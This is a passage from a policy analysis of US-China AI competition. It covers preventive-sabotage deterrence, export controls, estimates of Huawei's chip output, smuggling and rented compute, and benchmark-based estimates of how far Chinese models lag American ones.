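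Secrecy about finished systems also makes agreements to slow down harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that can use new capabilities internally before outsiders observe them. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

### Whether anyone would attack, and whether it would work

Political scientists attribute the logic of preventive attack to a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing can hold it to the promise once it is strong. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight now. Hendrycks and Khoja apply this to AI, writing that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

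A would-be attacker gains if an attack reduces its expected loss from domination by more than the expected loss from war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that domination would mean a loss of 1,000 units and an attack would cut the chance of it from 20% to 10%. The attack is then worth 100 units. If it also carries a 5% risk of a war that would mean a loss of 3,000, the expected loss from war is 150, and a sensible government does not attack. If domination looks likelier and the attack would cut the chance from 40% to 20%, the benefit rises to 200 and attacking becomes worthwhile. Threats of preventive attack should therefore be least believable early on, when domination looks less likely, even though the project is easiest to disrupt then.

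Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give several reasons to think an attack is unlikely. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They might also doubt that superintelligence brings dominance, particularly while their own laboratories are only months behind. Most governments also still regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

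Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work or that its effects would last. Owners can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, divide it among many sites, or put computers underground. If they are right, an attack would do less damage and would also be less likely, because a state that expects an attack to fail has little reason to risk one.

They also object more broadly that the nuclear analogy fails. A missile launch is unmistakable and its source is known, and a country with nuclear-armed submarines can almost always retaliate. AI development is gradual, so a state can use what strategists call salami tactics, taking many small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war.

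Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this and reject the rest:

- On retaliation, they answer that MAIM is a threat to disrupt a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither a surviving second-strike force nor proof of who carried out an attack. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.
- On unclear limits, they point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.
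- On effectiveness, they argue that today's AI data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take significant time and effort, at a heavy cost to competitiveness.
- On norms, they expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they come to understand the stakes.

The answer about effectiveness is persuasive for now, but only while frontier training needs huge sites. The answer about retaliation is incomplete. The attacker needs no second-strike force to disable a data centre, but the victim may have one, and the attacker has to worry about it.

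RAND and Hendrycks disagree most deeply about escalation. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed limits and a clear ladder of lesser measures would reduce it. Organising threats probably makes accidents less likely if states would attack anyway, but a doctrine that normalises sabotage adds a danger if they would otherwise have tolerated each other's projects. Researchers disagree widely about which is the case, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict.

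In a later RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs projects to stay vulnerable. Resilience lowers what an attacker can hope to gain, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

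### What older theories of coercion predict

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that every coercive threat contains a promise. "Stop or I shoot" works only if the other person believes they won't be shot if they stop. He also distinguished deterring an action from compelling one, and thought compelling was usually harder because the target has to give way visibly and by a deadline.

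Schelling's theory predicts that a rival will change its AI strategy when the demand is specific and compliance brings relief. An example is "Do not let AI systems design their successors unsupervised, and we will leave your data centres alone." A demand to "stay behind us" fails this test because the target would have to accept permanent weakness. An export control with no stated condition for its removal gives the target nothing to concede, so it can only adapt. Two recent proposals focus on assurance, the neglected half of the bargain. *Demonstrating Restraint* explores how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if it had AI capable of doing so. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Such assurances have to overcome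 the commitment problem, but they might only need to make an adversary less afraid, not win its trust.

The political scientist Robert Pape compared 33 bombing campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguished punishment, which aims to hurt a population enough that its government gives in, from denial, which aims to convince the government that it cannot achieve its goal by fighting on. He concluded that punishment rarely worked, because modern states and their citizens will bear great suffering for goals they care about. He found that denial worked more often but required nearly as much force as outright victory.

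If Pape's argument holds for AI, attacks meant to hurt a rival will strengthen its resolve, or at least fail to weaken it. The rival would give up only if it came to believe that its data centres would never run long enough to be useful. Convincing it would be hard, because if a programme's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an attacker must destroy 60% of it every year just to hold it level. Pape's findings may not fully apply to AI, since he studied governments at war, usually over territory. A government may care less about an AI project than about a province, or more if it believes that superintelligence will decide who rules.

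His distinction between denial and punishment makes the RAND objection more precise. An attack that only takes away the programme is denial, which gives a state no reason not to try. Adding punishment makes L larger than G, but Pape found punishment the least effective approach, and it is also the most likely to start a war.

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why economic pressure so often falls on countries that resist it. A government that expects future conflict with another concedes little, even when resistance is expensive, because it worries that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute and earn it a reputation for giving way. The same expectation makes the other state eager to impose sanctions, because it cares more about harming a rival than about its own losses. Allies expect fewer future disputes, so a threat alone can persuade them to concede.

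Drezner's theory predicts that China will make few political concessions in return for access to American processors, and that Washington will keep the controls anyway. It also predicts that the Netherlands and Japan will yield much sooner. Both did adopt controls similar to the American ones, although they may have had their own security reasons. But the theory is about concessions, and an export control can slow a rival that concedes nothing.

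### Destroying a supplier that both sides need

Most of these arguments assume that an attack hurts only its target. The main exception is an attack on Taiwan's chip factories. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's AI chips, so wrecking its plants would hold back the American AI industry. It would also hold back many other industries, including companies in the attacking country that rely on Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery.

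Whether mutual harm deters an attack depends on how the harm is divided. Suppose country A gets 100 AI chips a year and country B gets 40, with 90 of A's and 30 of B's coming from the same factory. Destroying the factory would leave each country with 10. B would lose three-quarters of its supply, which is a strong reason not to attack, but it would also draw level with A. A government that cares mainly about its relative position, as Drezner expects of adversaries, might accept that loss.

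A successful export ban on AI chips from Taiwan would remove one of China's reasons to keep the island's factories safe. If A's ban had already cut B off from the factory and B now made 15 chips a year at home, the factory's destruction would leave B's supply of AI chips unchanged, while A's would still fall from 100 a year to ten. This effect is limited because China also depends on Taiwan for many other kinds of chips, and because A would keep its larger stock of installed chips, so its lead would shrink slowly even though deliveries from the factory stopped at once.

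Threatening the same harm to both sides can also serve defence. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, writing in the US Army journal *Parameters*, suggested that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Beijing might well doubt the threat, since carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy and deprive America of chips, so McKinney and Harris considered making the destruction automatic. That would make the threat credible by removing the choice, as Schelling described, but a false alarm would then cause an economic catastrophe. The plan also works only if the plants matter greatly to Beijing's decision, and China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips.

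## Chip counts: what the export controls have done to China's compute

American rules bar Chinese companies from using TSMC or other foreign factories to make advanced AI chips. The number of new AI chips China can own therefore depends heavily on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, and on the domestic companies that supply Huawei with processors and memory. Analysts estimate Huawei's output from its suppliers' capacity and its own stockpiles, then compare it with Nvidia's.

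### From wafers to H100-equivalents

Factories print processors onto wafers, round slices of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and cut each wafer into rectangular dies. The supply of working dies is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the yield, the share of dies that work. Huawei's recent Ascend AI chips contain two dies each, so an analyst halves the supply of working dies to estimate how many chips Huawei can make. The chips also need memory, so the analyst makes a second estimate from the memory available and uses the lower of the two as the estimate of finished chips.

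Memory supply limited chip production in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 two-die chips. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips.

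Because chips differ greatly in power, the last step converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,000 by the number of bits, 8, gives a total processing performance of about 8,000. The H100's is roughly 16,000, so each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100.

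In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimated the year's chip output from each source of memory, for a total of 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table reconstructs that total by counting each older Ascend 910C as 0.8 H100-equivalents, the value that makes the figures add up.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
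| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.8 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

These equivalents probably overstate Huawei's compute. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek found the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, and using that value would lower the total by about 10%. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

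Huawei replaced the 910C with a weaker chip, the Ascend 950. McGuire thinks this could mean that SMIC is struggling, and that TSMC had illicitly made most or all of the 910C's dies. A calculation of yields supports a similar explanation. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres and the 950's about 400, so a wafer holds roughly 80 of the larger or 143 of the smaller. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 40% of the smaller dies work, as industry insiders estimate for SMIC, only about 22% of the larger ones would work at the same density of defects. A wafer would then supply nine 910Cs, equivalent to about 7 H100s, or 29 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 14, so switching to the weaker chip would double the computing power Huawei gets from each wafer.

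### Estimates of Huawei's output

McGuire collected the estimates available in 2025 and built two scenarios of his own. The shares in the table compare Huawei's annual output with Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | | |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | | |
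| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | | |
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

If Epoch AI is right, the estimates for 2025 were too low. McGuire called 800,000 chips an aggressive assumption, since it was twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI later arrived at the same figure. The Commerce Department's estimate was a quarter of that. Its officials administer the controls, which gave them a reason to prefer a low number, but they may also have judged China's factories correctly and overlooked the foreign parts in the chips. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

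Epoch AI's figure for 2026 lies halfway between McGuire's two cases and matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. The report is only modest confirmation, because Huawei benefits from looking like a dependable supplier.

McGuire's forecast of Huawei's share has been much more accurate than the forecasts of its chip count. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia sells about four times as many chips and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average. The two analyses' estimates of Huawei's output differ by hundreds of thousands of chips, but in both it is very small compared with Nvidia's.

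Counting chips also exaggerates Huawei's growth. Its chip count nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. But if the 800,000 chips of 2025 were all 910Cs, they provided 640,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, so computing power grew by less than 40%. Growth was faster if many were older, weaker models. By comparison, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide was growing 2.5-fold a year.

### Stockpiles

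Before export controls were extended to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei obtained processor dies less openly. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, production that McGuire calls illicit. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips, almost twice Huawei's output for all of 2025.

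Huawei's recent output is therefore a poor measure of what China can make alone. About 44% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on foreign HBM, and only 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The rest comes from the 950PR, whose slower memory suits only part of the work of running a finished model. A ban on parts can take two years to affect output if the buyer has stockpiled two years' supply, so 2027 will be a better test of the HBM controls than 2025 or 2026.

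### Smuggling

Street prices are the best public evidence that banned chips still reach China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says sellers in mainland China were offering servers with eight H200s for more than six million yuan, about $900,000, at the end of October. The H200 price had tripled in a year. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Smugglers were evidently getting some chips through, but too few to meet demand.

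Prosecutions give a rough idea of the size of single operations. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* reports that a contractor for the American server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion chip diversion case linked to China. At the late 2025 H200 server price of about $37,500 per chip, that sum would buy about 67,000 H200s. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more and faster memory, so those chips would equal about 8% of Huawei's output for 2026. Court cases cover only the operations that investigators catch, but the sum in a case may include goods that never arrived.

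Smuggled memory also adds to Huawei's output, since a small parcel of HBM can complete many chips. Epoch AI attributes 80,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to smuggled HBM, in addition to the smuggled memory already in the 910C stock. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its entire domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. That much HBM would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

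### Rented compute abroad

Renting American chips abroad was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cut Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's B300 chip costs roughly $40,000, according to Epoch AI, and the chip's specifications make it equivalent to about 3.4 H100s. If all the lost revenue came from B300s, it would represent 3.7 to 5.3 million H100-equivalents, four to six times Huawei's output for 2026.

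That is an upper bound, because the revenue also includes sales of networking equipment and the rule affects customers in five countries who may never have served a Chinese company. Even a quarter of it would rival everything Huawei makes. Counts of chips inside China leave all of this out, so they are a poor measure of what Chinese developers can use.

Nvidia says the rule will not reduce its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. If so, the rule will move compute from Chinese users to others without reducing the world's total.

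The rule does not end the rentals at once. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. A developer could also rent from many separate sites below the rule's threshold, which would be adequate for serving customers but awkward for a large training run.

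### Chips below the thresholds

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that stay just within American limits. The H20, a degraded version of the H200, was the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China before December 2025. McGuire calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, so a million H20s would have only as much as about 160,000 H100s.

The latest such product is the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers. The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, another Reuters report, says the three companies had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference (running finished models). Orders from all of China exceeded six million, while Nvidia could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. One source said buyers might get 5 to 10% of what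 they ordered, which would mean 300,000 to 600,000 cards for China.

None of these cards could affect China's compute in 2026, since the first commercial deliveries are due in early 2027, according to NDTV Profit. The orders are better evidence of scarcity than of supply. Chinese buyers had previously shown little interest in restricted chips, which they considered expensive for their performance. Customers who expect rationing also often order more than they need.

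### Sales of the H20 and H200 in 2026

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer chips arrived than those approvals suggest because Beijing imposed its own limits. CNA cites a July report in *The Information* that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, and that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Small quantities had also come through intermediaries, while about 600,000 were still waiting in Hong Kong.

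Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, shortly before it announced the halt to licensed shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say whether the halt was permanent, but the company has left these chips out of its sales forecast.

Press accounts disagree about what the $2.4 billion bought. The Vanguard USA describes it as H200 sales, but Financial Express points out that Nvidia reported a total for its licensed Hopper products and did not say how much came from the H200. The H20 belongs to the same generation, so the total could include some H20s. If all the money went on H200s at $37,500 each, it paid for 64,000 chips.

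This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth over $20 billion at the same price and more than $10 billion at half that price. Most of them must have come from sales in other quarters, from resellers, or from sales that Nvidia had not yet recorded. Reuters' two anonymous sources may also have overstated the number.

The disagreement over whether China "got" the chips is partly about whether Hong Kong counts as China. American export law treats it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already been exported to China under that law. But Beijing has not let such chips into the mainland, where the companies that ordered them want to use them. As of late November 2026, American law still allowed licensed sales, but Nvidia had stopped making them, and most of the chips in the region were idle.

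McGuire's warning about the H200 has not come true so far. He calculated that exporting three million in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If all ten approved companies received 10,000 chips each, China would get 100,000, about 3% of the number in his scenario. He also thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win access to better chips. Beijing still held back most of the better chips after winning that access, so bargaining cannot have been its only motive.

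The idle chips also make it harder to judge what the American controls did in 2026. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. China could have relieved a good part of its shortage by letting them in, so that part was Beijing's choice.

### A growing market share during a shortage

Huawei has gained market share in China while its customers complain of too few chips. Both can happen because market share is a supplier's portion of the chips sold, and it excludes chips that buyers wanted but could not get. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips and get 90 from abroad and 10 from domestic makers. A few years later they want 200, but imports have fallen to 10 and domestic makers supply 50. The domestic share has risen from 10% to 83%, but buyers now get 60 chips instead of 100, and those meet only 30% of their demand.

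If Nvidia stops selling AI chips in China, Huawei's share of the market rises even in a year when Huawei makes no more chips than before. Something like this seems to have happened. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the restrictions had cut his company's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. The price of smuggled servers and the rush for desktop cards show that Huawei has not filled the gap.

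### Whether the controls bind

McGuire writes that China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had bought the same share of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, they would have received roughly 4.6 to 5.8 million. Huawei's 880,000 is less than a fifth of that. If those purchases had grown 2.5-fold a year, they would have passed Huawei's present level about two years earlier.

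The true delay is probably shorter than two years. The calculation leaves out other Chinese chip designers, smuggled chips, the H200s that arrived and, above all, rented compute. It also assumes that Beijing would have let Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia at the old rate, which is doubtful given how it has treated the H200. Renting, however, gives a developer compute without giving China the chips, and Washington can take that access away, as it has begun to do.

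The case against the controls is that they have helped Huawei grow. Huawei sold far more chips than American officials predicted, and it gained its customers partly because the controls drove Nvidia out. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang's view that conceding the Chinese market harms the United States. Nvidia stood to earn billions if it could sell there, but he may still be right about the long-term effect. As more Chinese developers work on Ascend chips, more people find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI, which has no comparable sales at stake, also thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest.

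Huawei has also worked around its weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, whereas Nvidia's current standard rack links 72. Distant chips have to share connections, so the system's real performance depends on the task and the software. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT chip has as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but only about 30% as much arithmetic capacity. Serving users often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so the 950DT may be decent value for running a chatbot even though it is poor for training.

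On quantity, however, the evidence favours McGuire. He wrote his article to argue against the H200 sales, but he chose assumptions generous to Huawei so that his conclusion would not depend on low estimates. Epoch AI reached a similar share by a different method, though both draw on SemiAnalysis for parts of their data. Huawei's sales growth shows that the controls created a protected market for it. But Huawei made up less than a fifth of China's lost compute in 2026, so the controls still limit how much compute China has.

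The limits on equipment and memory are also easier to attribute to foreign controls than the shortage of Nvidia chips is, because Beijing does not want to keep equipment or memory out. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC fits with the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly half TSMC's density through 2030.

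### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to density, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per chip, both of which raise the risk of defects. Even if the plan succeeds, the Ascend 970 of late 2028 will only approach the performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's in 2026 and should be more than 17 times as powerful in 2027. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, whereas Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028.

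Memory production is growing much faster than chip quality. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its monthly HBM production from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028.

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors, usable HBM and computing power per gigabyte of HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's plants supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times. Huawei's extra memory narrows the gap less than it otherwise would because its processors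 fall further behind over the same period.

A gap that halves every two years from 2028 would take about 13 years to close. Epoch AI also considered a much faster expansion, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia ships in 2026 but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2028.

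## Model tests: whether less compute has meant weaker AI

Most estimates from 2026 put China's capability lag in AI between about four and eight months. This lag is the time between a leading country's model reaching a test score and a rival's model reaching the same score. Chinese developers are short of chips and have perhaps a tenth of their American rivals' compute, so the lag looks small if compute decides how good a model is. Either export controls have done little to Chinese AI, or something else is masking their effect.

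### How testers measure a lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which it beat, but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed its score. Both lags are correct, and they differ because American scores jumped from below Kimi K2.6's to above it.

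To avoid relying on a single score, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favours open models, since one counts as level if it scores higher in just 5% of the statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

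### Open against closed is a different comparison from China against the United States

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the lag of open models behind closed ones, which developers let people use without releasing the parameters. Epoch AI also compared countries, and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its estimate of the open-model lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months. One reason for the difference is that American companies such as Meta also release open models, which were often the most capable ones available in the early years. The two studies may also have used different rules for deciding when one model had caught up with another.

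By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so the two comparisons had moved closer together. They could separate again without any change in Chinese ability, because the open-weight lag also depends on which models companies choose to release, and those choices have no fixed relation to how many chips a country has. The lag would grow if Alibaba stopped releasing its best models, and it would disappear immediately if OpenAI released one of its own.

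### One model, five lags

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests of Chinese models. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. The results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a third estimate, based on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

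| Tester | Tests | GLM-5.2 performs like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

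Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI disagreed because of the results on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On a published set of school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and Opus 4.8 scored 97%. A test that every good model passes does not show a lag, and developers can tune their models to a test they have seen.

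UK AISI's long attacks have 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its overall estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. That estimate also covers DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but it understates that model's lag. V4 Pro matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but in a long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the leading model on cyber tasks even when new.

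For overall ability, CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag would have been about two. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which protects against picking unflattering ones. It then analysed the scores much as an examiner would analyse pupils' answers. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

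p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's rescaled version, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which also came out in April 2026, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has an institutional interest in results that show China behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's picture of a widening gap, noting that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one. But there are also reasons to doubt DeepSeek's own numbers that don't come from CAISI. The analysis *How far behind are open models* concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although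 running the open models through outside hosting companies may have exaggerated the difference. A project page from SPAR (2026) reports that developers' own scores exceed independent ones by five percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the US and China.

### Results from July to November 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, prompted renewed claims that China had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that its benchmark results, taken at face value, put it level with American models only weeks old. Its cyber results were much weaker. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome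 browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws.

A lag in months can miss such a difference, because it can be measured only for levels that the follower has already reached. American models' cyber ability jumped in April 2026, and UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how long open models would take to match that jump. The lags reported in autumn are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September for open models judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. Since these tests differ from those of July, this is only weak evidence that the lag has grown. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave up to nine months as a possible lag, which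 is closer to a forecast than a measurement.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on one mathematics test and by 34 on PortBench.

### How much there is to explain

In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The formula for lost compute gives a rough estimate of the resulting lag. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, so a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would trail by ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

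The measured lag of seven months corresponds to a gap in effective compute of about fivefold (15 to the power of 7/12). With a tenfold shortage of compute, Chinese developers would therefore need to get only about twice as much out of each unit as their American rivals. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the expected lag is 14 months and the necessary advantage is about threefold. Either way, compute could matter a great deal and still leave a lag of only a few months, because the field moves so fast that a tenfold shortage sets a developer back only about a year.

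### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a company that did without the best chips. Its technical report on V3, released in December 2024, put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. The run used 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 57 days on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It acknowledged that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. In *Nature* in 2025, the company wrote that it spent another $294,000 turning V3 into R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

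Both models used Nvidia's H800, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with the October 2022 rules. It does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. V3 used several methods to save compute, memory or communication:

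- Mixture of experts: V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of one). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 14.8 trillion tokens required 3.3 trillion trillion operations.
- Compressed attention: the model stores a compact summary of the text it has already read, which takes up less of the chip's memory.
- Low precision: most of the heavy arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones.
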